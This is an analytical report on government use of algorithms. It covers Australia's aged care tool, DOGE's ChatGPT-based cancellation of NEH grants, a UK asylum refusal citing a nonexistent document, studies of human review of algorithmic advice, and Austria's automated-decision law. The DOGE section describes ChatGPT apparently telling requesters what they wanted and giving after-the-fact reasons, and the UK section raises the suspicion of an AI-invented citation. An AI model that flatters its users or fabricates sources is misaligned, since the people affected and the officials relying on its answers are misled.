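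He also criticised how the department supervised assessors. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, UA.News' summary of The Guardian's coverage, reports that the department had not checked that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, or ensured that the assessment organisations met the quality controls in their contracts. The results depend entirely on the answers assessors enter, so competent people need to collect them. These failures therefore undermine the consistency argument more directly than the lack of an override does.

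EconoTimes reports that Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because public information did not explain how it turned answers into results. He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was that agencies should publish the rules behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a way to seek review. The second was to create a monitoring body.

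The department's staff had considered publication in October 2025, when an official wrote in an email, apparently about the first of these recommendations, that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". An algorithm built from conditions and regression equations is easy to inspect, but only for people who have the equations. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result.

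The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the assessments from 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial in which assessors collect data is also a poor test of a rule requiring them to accept the result.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's article reports him saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but he was presumably relying on complaints rather than a count. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint, from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. This case is a good reason to investigate the priority algorithm, but it can't show how common such cases are. Anderson's findings about law, supervision and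 transparency don't depend on the error rate.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The department only "noted" the main one, which was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

### What the government has offered instead

The government had resisted an override for most of the year. In March, Rae told ABC Melbourne that the tool was "doing a good job". When an interviewer on ABC Radio National pressed him on whether a human could override the classification, he replied that "an algorithm is just a process".

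Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they believed the result was wrong. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the Senate had passed the bill by early July, although Labor, the governing party, opposed it. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Rae promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight.

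In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer complex cases to the department when the funding doesn't seem to match a person's needs. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which represents people using aged care, called the idea sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and the appeal process clarified. Anderson doubted that referrals would be enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review process for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to start in January 2027.

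Escalating difficult cases to a small central team would keep most of the consistency that the department wants. But assessors would need time to refer those cases, and a dying person may not be able to wait for a decision from Canberra. More importantly, if section 81-10 leaves a delegate no choice of level, a department official would need a separate power to choose a different one. Without that power, the official could only check the assessment answers and run the algorithm again.

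A Senate committee has since sided with the Ombudsman. The Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* inquiry began three days after the programme did and covered co-payments, prices, hardship and access to care. Its interim report, published in late November 2026, made 19 recommendations. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that the committee wants clinicians to be able to override the assessment algorithms. Head Topics adds that the committee asked for the law to be changed immediately so that clinicians can do this at the point of assessment, which would help people sooner than a referral to the department.

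Some senators argued that the algorithms often underestimate people's needs and so ration care. The committee's chair, Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, alleged that the system was withholding packages. Rae replied that Labor had effectively doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion since 2022. That increase is relevant to the charge of rationing, but it doesn't address the complaint that clinicians can't correct mistakes they see.

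The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. The review could settle what the Ombudsman left open if independent clinicians assess a random sample of older people without seeing the tool's results. They would need to record people who got too much funding as well as those who got too little, because people who got too much have no reason to complain.

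## United States: humanities grants cancelled on ChatGPT's answers

In April 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body President Trump had set up in January, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). For many of them, the recorded reason was a one-sentence answer from ChatGPT. Unlike Australian assessors, who must accept the aged care algorithm's result, the DOGE staff were free to ignore ChatGPT's answers, but they adopted them. The cancellation letters went out under the name of an official who didn't know that anyone had used a chatbot.

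The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and teaching. Outside experts normally review each application, staff make recommendations, a national council advises, and the chair decides. Federal judge McMahon heard two lawsuits over the cancellations, and her opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. According to the opinion, the agency hardly ever took a grant back. One official with about two decades at NEH could recall only a couple of terminations, and in the examples he remembered, the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

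### How DOGE compiled the list

In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Before any grants were cancelled, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed those awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

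On 12 March, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". NEH sent its own spreadsheet the next day, and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox worked from the short project descriptions in it and read none of the applications.

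Fox then used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that NEH's staff had rated "not applicable". He entered each grant's description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no followed by a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The judge cites 1,162 spreadsheet rows for this step.

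Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with NEH's ratings to make the final lists, which had a column headed "DEI Rationale". DOGE presented the lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. McDonald later testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used and didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end.

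DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature with his permission, and sent them from an address outside NEH's official email. One version, which the judge reproduces, said that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It didn't mention DEI or the particular project, and it left out the reasons ChatGPT had given in the spreadsheet, so recipients had nothing specific to dispute. The English professor Elizabeth Kadetsky lost a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft four weeks before it was due to start. She says NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write the book.

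### What ChatGPT answered

A whaling museum wanted money for displays in a new pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton. ChatGPT classed the project as DEI because it would "create an inclusive and impactful experience", words taken almost directly from the museum's description. It gave the same classification to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, for "preserving and celebrating" Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also classed an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI, for highlighting "themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience".

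The Albany answer makes no sense under any usual definition of DEI. But the anthology does concern a persecuted minority, and a careful person asked whether it related "at all" to DEI might also have said yes. Much of the fault therefore lies in the question, because most work in the humanities is about some group of people and "at all" includes even a slight connection.

McMahon suggests that the repeated requests may also have signalled that DOGE wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and that ChatGPT gave answers to match. This is plausible because chatbots tend to agree with their users, but she cites no test of it. One test would be to enter the same grant descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI, and count how many answers change.

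The explanations are also weaker evidence of how ChatGPT reached its answers than they appear. A language model writes in order, and Fox had told it to begin with yes or no. Unless his version reasoned before answering, as some do, it wrote the explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can't have contributed to the verdict. ChatGPT's explanation for the Albany house may be only a plausible sentence to follow the word "yes", whereas the condition behind a rule-based refusal determines the outcome.

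### The ruling of May 2026

*Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a summary by the law firm Feldesman, dates the ruling to 7 May. McMahon ruled for the grant recipients and the scholarly associations on three grounds.

First, DOGE had no legal power over the grants, because Congress gave authority over NEH's funding to its chair and no statute gave any to DOGE. The government had told the Supreme Court in a different case that DOGE's role was purely advisory. But the judge found that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions, and she called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf".

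The cancellations also violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government may choose its own message, but NEH grants support other people's speech, and officials may not withdraw them because they dislike the ideas expressed. Congress may limit what a programme pays for, but it had set no such limit here. It had instead told NEH to give "particular regard" to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions.

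The third ground was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees against the federal government. Ascher's *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) explains that DOGE cancelled grants because the projects referred to a particular race, gender or other protected group. One reason ChatGPT gave was "The book explores a Black-led project." The judge found that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

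The free speech ruling did not depend on whether ChatGPT had classified a project correctly. The whaling museum was entitled to the same protection as the anthology, because DOGE had cancelled both grants for ideas it believed the projects expressed. The cancellations would still have been unlawful if a better model had produced a less absurd list.

### "The devil made me do it"

The government blamed ChatGPT for any viewpoint discrimination. It said Fox had used the chatbot only to draw context from the descriptions and to "inform" the rationale, and Fox called its answers an intermediary step. McMahon compared blaming ChatGPT to the catchphrase of a television comedy character who blamed the devil for her own behaviour.

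She attributed the classifications to the government because DOGE had selected the tool, chosen the criterion, written the prompt, and adopted the answers as its justification for ending the grants. Neither Fox nor the government could identify any case in which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Fox also defended some of the answers under oath, saying that a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI" because it was about marginalised female voices.

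The judge added that lawyers who file briefs citing cases that AI invented could make the same excuse, and that courts punish them anyway. The comparison is good because in both situations someone with a duty to check a text puts their name, or another official's, to it without checking.

Her reasoning is convincing on these facts, but they were unusually clear because Fox had typed the unlawful criterion into the prompt himself. If an agency had bought a finished product and never seen the instructions inside it, attributing the criterion to the agency would be harder, although the agency would still have adopted the results.

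The judge ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Feldesman adds that the government may not spend the money on anything else. The case has since gone to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court is still considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The appeals court could therefore narrow or overturn the ruling.

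### How much the model decided

ChatGPT's answers seem to account for only some of the roughly 1,400 cancellations, based on the numbers in the opinion. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE ended solely because it had classed them as related to DEI, and some of those classifications may have come from NEH's own ratings. That leaves about 420 on the lists for other reasons.

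Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT meant cancellation. A no gave a grant little protection, because DOGE also wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. The grants that survived were largely for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. The whaling museum would probably have lost its money even if ChatGPT had answered no.

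People set the criterion, decided what each answer would lead to, and carried out the terminations. The model classified each grant and gave a reason. Formally, this was decision support, because Fox could have overruled any answer. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the descriptions, which also counts against calling the cancellations fully automated, but the judge found no evidence that either man had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons.

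There was no meaningful human involvement either, since none of the three people who took part provided any real review. McDonald had the legal authority, but Fox and Cavanaugh controlled the outcome. He didn't know where the reasons came from, and they hadn't read the applications.

ChatGPT's most important contribution was probably the reasons it supplied. Someone who has to explain in their own words why a Dutch colonial house is a DEI project will soon notice that it isn't one. Fox could fill the column of reasons without working through a thousand such explanations himself. McDonald considered the rationales at his deposition and agreed that several of them did not identify any DEI component.

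### A British asylum refusal

In July 2026, a judge in the United Kingdom found that the Home Office had refused a woman asylum based on a document that seems never to have existed. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports that she had fled Morocco with her child after what she described as forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse. She said her husband, a powerful man with a criminal conviction, would kill her if she went back.

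The refusal letter cited a country policy and information note dated July 2021. Officials use these public documents to judge whether a country is safe for someone to return to. According to the letter, the note showed that Morocco offered sufficient protection to women in her position.

The woman appealed to the first-tier tribunal, where a judge relied on the note and rejected her case. She appealed again to the Upper Tribunal, and this time the judge raised concerns that nobody could find it. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*, which relays a report in The Guardian, quotes the decision of 14 July: "It appears that no such CPIN has ever existed." (CPIN is the abbreviation for these notes.)

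That finding is about the document. Human Trafficking Search goes further in its headline, claiming that the Home Office used evidence invented by AI. This is a reasonable suspicion, since language models do invent references that look real, but an official could also have misremembered a title or date, or copied a faulty paragraph from an earlier letter.

The Home Office does have tools that could produce such an error. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing, describes two that run on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. One summarises asylum interviews. The other, fully rolled out by July 2025, answers caseworkers' questions about country policy documents. Alsherif and Deen argue that both tools may be unlawful, and warn that they can omit facts that matter to a decision because they generate new text instead of only retrieving what exists. This shows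 that caseworkers had access to a tool of the relevant kind, but doesn't connect that tool to the Moroccan woman's letter.

If no such note existed, whoever issued the refusal can't have read it. That is a serious failure whether or not AI was involved. The tribunal system corrected it only on the second attempt, and only because a judge looked for the source instead of assuming the department had one.

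### How the reasons came to light

Unlike the British letter, which named a source that a judge could look for, the American letters named none. It took a year of litigation to find out how DOGE had chosen the grants. The government first gave the court 27 documents, which contained nothing about DOGE's role, keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and NEH's leaders under oath.

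These records changed the result. In 2025, before the records came out, the judge thought the plaintiffs hadn't shown they were likely to prove that DOGE exceeded its powers, but a year later they won on that claim.

Some of the most damaging evidence came from ChatGPT's answers. Ascher points out that courts very rarely see discriminatory motives stated so bluntly. An official who read the descriptions and marked projects for cancellation without ChatGPT might have left no explanation. Fox's spreadsheet recorded the question and ChatGPT's answer for each project, so anyone could compare them with the project's description.

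In the British case, the equivalent record would be the caseworker's prompts to any AI tool and the tool's replies. If the Home Office kept that record, it could establish whether a model had invented the note. Without it, a judge can show that the reference was false but may never learn where it came from.

Ascher sensibly advises agencies to use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. But both of these errors would have been easy to catch. Officials could have checked the whaling museum's classification by reading a short description, and the asylum letter by searching for a public document by its title. Requiring that officials be able to check the output would have made no difference in either case unless someone also had to record that they had checked it.

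## What officials do when an algorithm advises them

The DOGE staff who cancelled humanities grants could have overruled ChatGPT, but nobody could point to a case where they did. Governments that use software to decide about individuals often promise that a person will check its output. This check protects people only if officials notice the software's mistakes and act on them. Researchers have studied this in job centres, police forces, a child welfare hotline and a courtroom, with quite different results.

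### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that promises of human oversight create a false sense of security. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

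Green thinks people can't do what these policies expect. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them. Giving that person real discretion helps less than one might hope, because in most of the research he cites, people follow incorrect advice from algorithms and overrule correct advice. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

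Explanations and training don't solve the problem either. In some experiments, an explanation made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green attributes part of the difficulty to the task. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

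His other objection is that oversight policies shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detective had done a poor job, but the department had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and run experiments showing that people can oversee it. The experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and move on to the officials who would use the tool. The agency would then publish its case, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the algorithm before anyone used it. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments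 need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

He would leave a decision mostly to the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, he would not use the algorithm at all.

The demand for experiments is the best part of this proposal, because an agency can test whether its staff catch errors instead of assuming they do. The public vote seems less reliable, since a council can approve a bad tool, particularly one expected to save money. Some of the field evidence is also more encouraging about what people can do than Green's account, as he partly acknowledges.

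### Poland and Spain: officials who rarely disagree

In 2014, Poland began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each of which could apply for different kinds of help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and how long the person had been out of work. Some of these came from a computer-based interview, in which the clerk had to match what the person said to an option on a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options.

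About two-thirds of people went into the middle group, which got the most support. Around 30% went into a group for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

Clerks could reject the computer's choice of group, but according to early statistics they did so in just under one case in a hundred. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. The clerks' check mattered because job seekers could not appeal against the result, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the system. According to the same study, the tool classed about a third of the unemployed as lacking employment potential, and they formally lost access to most programmes for helping people into work.

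Many job centres were unhappy with profiling, even though clerks rarely overrode the computer. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. In many areas the computer's result was final, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes clerks adjusted the outcome to suit the job seeker. Because they picked the answers from the list, they could presumably have changed a profile by choosing a different answer, without overriding the result. If so, the 1% figure understates their influence.

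In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses the Polish system to study why frontline staff do or don't supervise software effectively. Earlier research concentrated on cognitive limitations that make people rely on machines too much. She finds that policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology also shape what staff do. This fits the evidence from the job centres, since a clerk who thinks the score is useless may still accept it because people are queuing, which is a result of workload rather than automation bias.

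In Spain, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Her score determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the system's score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

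*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same percentage. Eticas, a Spanish foundation, began this external audit in 2021 after the interior ministry did not take up its offer of an internal one. It concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Its figure probably comes from the 2014 study, which would make it rather old evidence for what officers do now. A summary on the AI Incident Database, apparently written by the auditors, adds that officers raise the assessed risk even less often when they feel overworked. The auditors caution that their sample did not represent victims in general.

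An officer who wrongly accepts a low score may leave a woman without protection she needs. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, takes its title from such a case. It reports that the victims interviewed rarely knew what part the algorithm had played. The government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, so nobody outside the government could tell how many of the scores that officers accepted were right.

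### Why a high agreement rate does not prove rubber-stamping

How often an official agrees with an algorithm is very weak evidence of how well she reviews its advice. Even so, people often cite agreement rates such as 95% or 99% as proof that officials merely sign what the computer gives them. Green reports that some European and British data protection guidance similarly warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

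Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer reverses 20 decisions, all of which were wrong. Another reverses 20 at random. Since one decision in 20 is wrong, the second reviewer can expect to correct about one error and introduce about 19 new ones.

| Reviewer | Results changed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining | Agreement with the software |
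|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Changes only wrong results | 20 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 98% |
| Changes results at random | 20 | About 1 | About 19 | About 68 | 98% |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The second and third reviewers both agree with the software 98% of the time, but the second removes two-fifths of its errors, while the third does more harm than someone who approves everything unread. The software is wrong in 5% of these cases, so even a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 95% of them. If it were wrong in only 1%, she would agree in 99%. An agency that set its staff a quota of disagreements could end up with more reviewers like the third.

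Green raises a related objection to calls for frequent overrides. He argues that if officials must constantly correct an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Reviewers can't have corrected more errors than the number of results they changed. Polish clerks changed fewer than ten profiles in every 1,000, so they corrected fewer than ten errors per 1,000 this way. If the software put 50 people in every 1,000 into the wrong group, more than 40 of them stayed there. Finding out whether this happened would require an independent estimate of the software's errors. An agency can get one by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's result, much as Canada does with some of its visa applications. It could also add a few results it knows are wrong to the ordinary queue and count how many its reviewers catch.

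### Allegheny County: scores that were wrong by accident

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave officials wrong advice about children at risk, which would be unethical to do deliberately. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to find out whether staff had followed the incorrect scores.

When somebody calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, staff decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. Two statistical models use records of past welfare contact, criminal justice and health to estimate how likely the county is to later remove the child from home or receive another call about the child. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool marks the investigation as "mandatory", but staff may still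 decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

For a time, some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers could later recalculate them and compare the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. They analysed 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

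Staff took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory mark, and afterwards 71%. They investigated 66% of the cases that the software showed as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked mandatory by mistake.

That difference of nine percentage points is modest, and a mistaken mark doesn't prove that the family needed no visit. The evidence is better for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Staff had apparently recognised danger that the software had missed.

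Staff were less good at recognising when the algorithm had exaggerated the danger. Except among the highest scores, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. This matters to parents who have done nothing wrong, because an investigation is intrusive even if it leads to no further action.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the work helped. Staff still had the access and time to look up the family's records, so they could see a previous report even when the software had counted it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which may not be true of their successors. The study can't separate these causes because it used past events that weren't planned as an experiment.

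Staff seem to have corrected individual results without discovering the fault behind them. The tool showed only a score, not the inputs, so each wrong score would have looked like an ordinary prediction error. The researchers suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if they had seen the inputs, but that a neat summary of the inputs might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. An agency therefore needs to let reviewers disagree with the tool and look for patterns in their disagreements.

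### A judge who received risk scores at random

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closer to measuring how advice affects a decision. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require cash bail. Kosuke Imai and his colleagues gave the judge an algorithm's recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, and withheld it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first real-world field experiment of this kind.

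The recommendation comes from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that she will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Further rules turn the scores into advice to release her or require bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on about 1,900 cases. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 70% of the time when the judge didn't, so most of that agreement would have occurred even if the judge hadn't seen the recommendation.

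Judging whether the decisions got better is harder. If someone has to pay bail, nobody can observe what she would have done if released without it. The researchers dealt with this by comparing the cases that came with a recommendation with those that didn't. Recommendations were assigned at random, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well if released without bail. That share is unknown, but it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

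The recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, which fits Green's scepticism about combining people and algorithms. Another result goes against him, because this judge was usually right to overrule the algorithm. Following it in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, significantly so for missed court dates and violent crime. The algorithm was too harsh, recommending cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%, with or without the recommendation.

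The researchers also tested what would have happened if a large language model had replaced the judge, and found that it too would have classified people less accurately. They published this in October 2024, and newer models might do better. The test also didn't measure how a judge would respond to a language model's advice, which could differ a lot from how a judge responds to a score. A judge given a score of 4 out of 6 has to work out what to make of it, whereas a language model can write a fluent paragraph of reasons that an official could paste into the decision. An experiment like the one in Dane County could test this by giving some officials the model's conclusion, others the conclusion with its reasons, and the rest nothing.

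### Following advice about some people and not others

Officials may question advice about one group and accept it about another, a difference that an average can hide. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this difference in experiments about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it.

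The participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. But in a second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a tendency the two researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers did not find the same pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

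Selective adherence would be especially harmful where an agency relies on reviewers to correct biased software, because they would correct the errors that affect some people but not others. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of it in Allegheny County. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases among both Black and white children, with a slightly larger increase for white children. Any agency that records its overrides can make a similar comparison.

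### Britain: software that selects and staff who decide

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the country's benefits, also has staff make the decision after software has done some of the work. In its own risk assessment of a tool for matching medical information, the department admits that staff may rely on the tool too much. This is better than claiming that human involvement has removed the risk, but the department would still need to measure how often staff accept a wrong match.

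In 2026, the department has been trying out a model that selects benefit claims for review, and staff decide what happens to each one. The reviewer isn't checking a recommendation in the usual sense, but if she knows that a model picked the claim, she may start by assuming that something is wrong with it. A claimant whose papers are slightly out of order could then do worse than an identical claimant whom the model passed over. The same problem arises with the claims that New Zealand's and Canada's software refers to staff.

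In a trial, the department could mix randomly chosen claims with those the model selected, without telling reviewers which were which. This would show whether the model finds more errors than random selection does. To test the model's influence on staff, the department could give two reviewers copies of the same files and tell only one of them that the model had selected them. If that reviewer found fault more often, the selection would be affecting decisions as well as the order of work.

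### When review changes the outcome

A reviewer needs the authority to change the result. Australian aged care assessors can't change it, so their skill can only affect the answers they enter. The authority can be limited. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop cases marked as mandatory, and they still dropped about a third of them.

An official also needs information that the software lacks or may have misread. The hotline staff had the call and the county's records. If an official sees only the score and a summary written by the same software, she can check whether the two agree, but not whether either is accurate. This is a serious weakness in any system where a language model summarizes the file for the person who is supposed to check the model's conclusion.

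Time is the easiest of these conditions to remove without anyone noticing. Polish clerks could change a profile but often lacked time to think about it, and Spanish officers reportedly made changes less often when they were overworked. An agency that introduces software to save staff time may be tempted to set caseloads by how long it takes an official to agree with the software, which would put the same pressure on staff as the production targets at Veterans Affairs.

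Finally, disagreeing must not be riskier than agreeing. A clerk who accepts a wrong score can blame the computer, but if she rejects a correct one, the error is hers, which may be why Polish clerks worried about their supervisors. Requiring a written reason for every override would add to this imbalance, but an agency can learn from the reasons where its software fails. It could keep them short and also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official agreed. Supervisors would then have to treat a careless acceptance as seriously as a careless override.

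An agency can also get an independent opinion by having officials write down a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which this helped. The extra step uses up much of the time the software saves, so an agency might reserve it for refusals and penalties, or for a sample of cases. The agency could also use the sample to estimate how often officials would have reached the same result without the software.

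Under these conditions, a reviewer can change a result, but the change may not be an improvement. The judge in Dane County could depart from the recommendations and often did, yet receiving them brought no measurable improvement.

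## What the law allows, and whose decision it is

In autumn 2026, Austria's parliament voted to let public authorities issue decisions that no official has reviewed. The change amends the General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG), the country's default procedural code. epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights organisation, points out that the code covers social assistance, building permits, business licences and subsidies, unless a more specific law sets its own procedure.

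### Austria's section 18a

Until this change, the code required an official to approve every written decision, including those a computer produced by the thousand. The government's bill, Österreichisches Parlament's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, adds section 18a, which removes the requirement for types of case named in a regulation. According to the explanatory notes, Österreichisches Parlament's *Erläuterungen*, a decision is fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. It still counts as fully automated if an official typed in the data or the authority spot-checks some decisions.

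Separate Austrian laws already allowed full automation in a few areas, such as the contribution that funds the public broadcaster ORF. The bill allows it across the administration and doesn't limit the software to approvals. It also extends section 18a to penal orders, which impose fines for minor offences without a full procedure first.

Under the bill, an authority may automate decisions only if it keeps a "decisive influence" on the process. This requires at least that the system is sufficiently traceable, an authority has tested it and documented the test, officials can intervene, and continuing checks ensure that the decisions are lawful. Each decision must state that it was fully automated. The authority must also list the automated procedures on its website, and may automate only cases that begin after it has done so.

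If an authority skips the testing or the checks, its decisions are unlawful but still take effect. Someone who doesn't object in time may be bound by one, and can't easily find out whether the authority tested the software properly. By contrast, a decision has no legal effect if no regulation or other law authorised the automation, or if the authority's electronic signature is missing.

The lower house passed the bill on 23 September, and the upper house, the Federal Council, approved it on 8 October, according to the parliamentary press release *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026). The law takes effect the day after its official publication. Authorities still need regulations specifying which cases qualify before they can automate any decisions under it.

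### Who chooses the procedures

The highest authority responsible for a subject makes the regulation. If it hasn't covered a type of case, the authority that handles those cases may regulate them itself. According to epicenter.works, the highest authority could be a federal minister, a state government or the council of one of about 2,092 municipalities, depending on the subject. A village council could therefore choose whether to let software decide some local matters.

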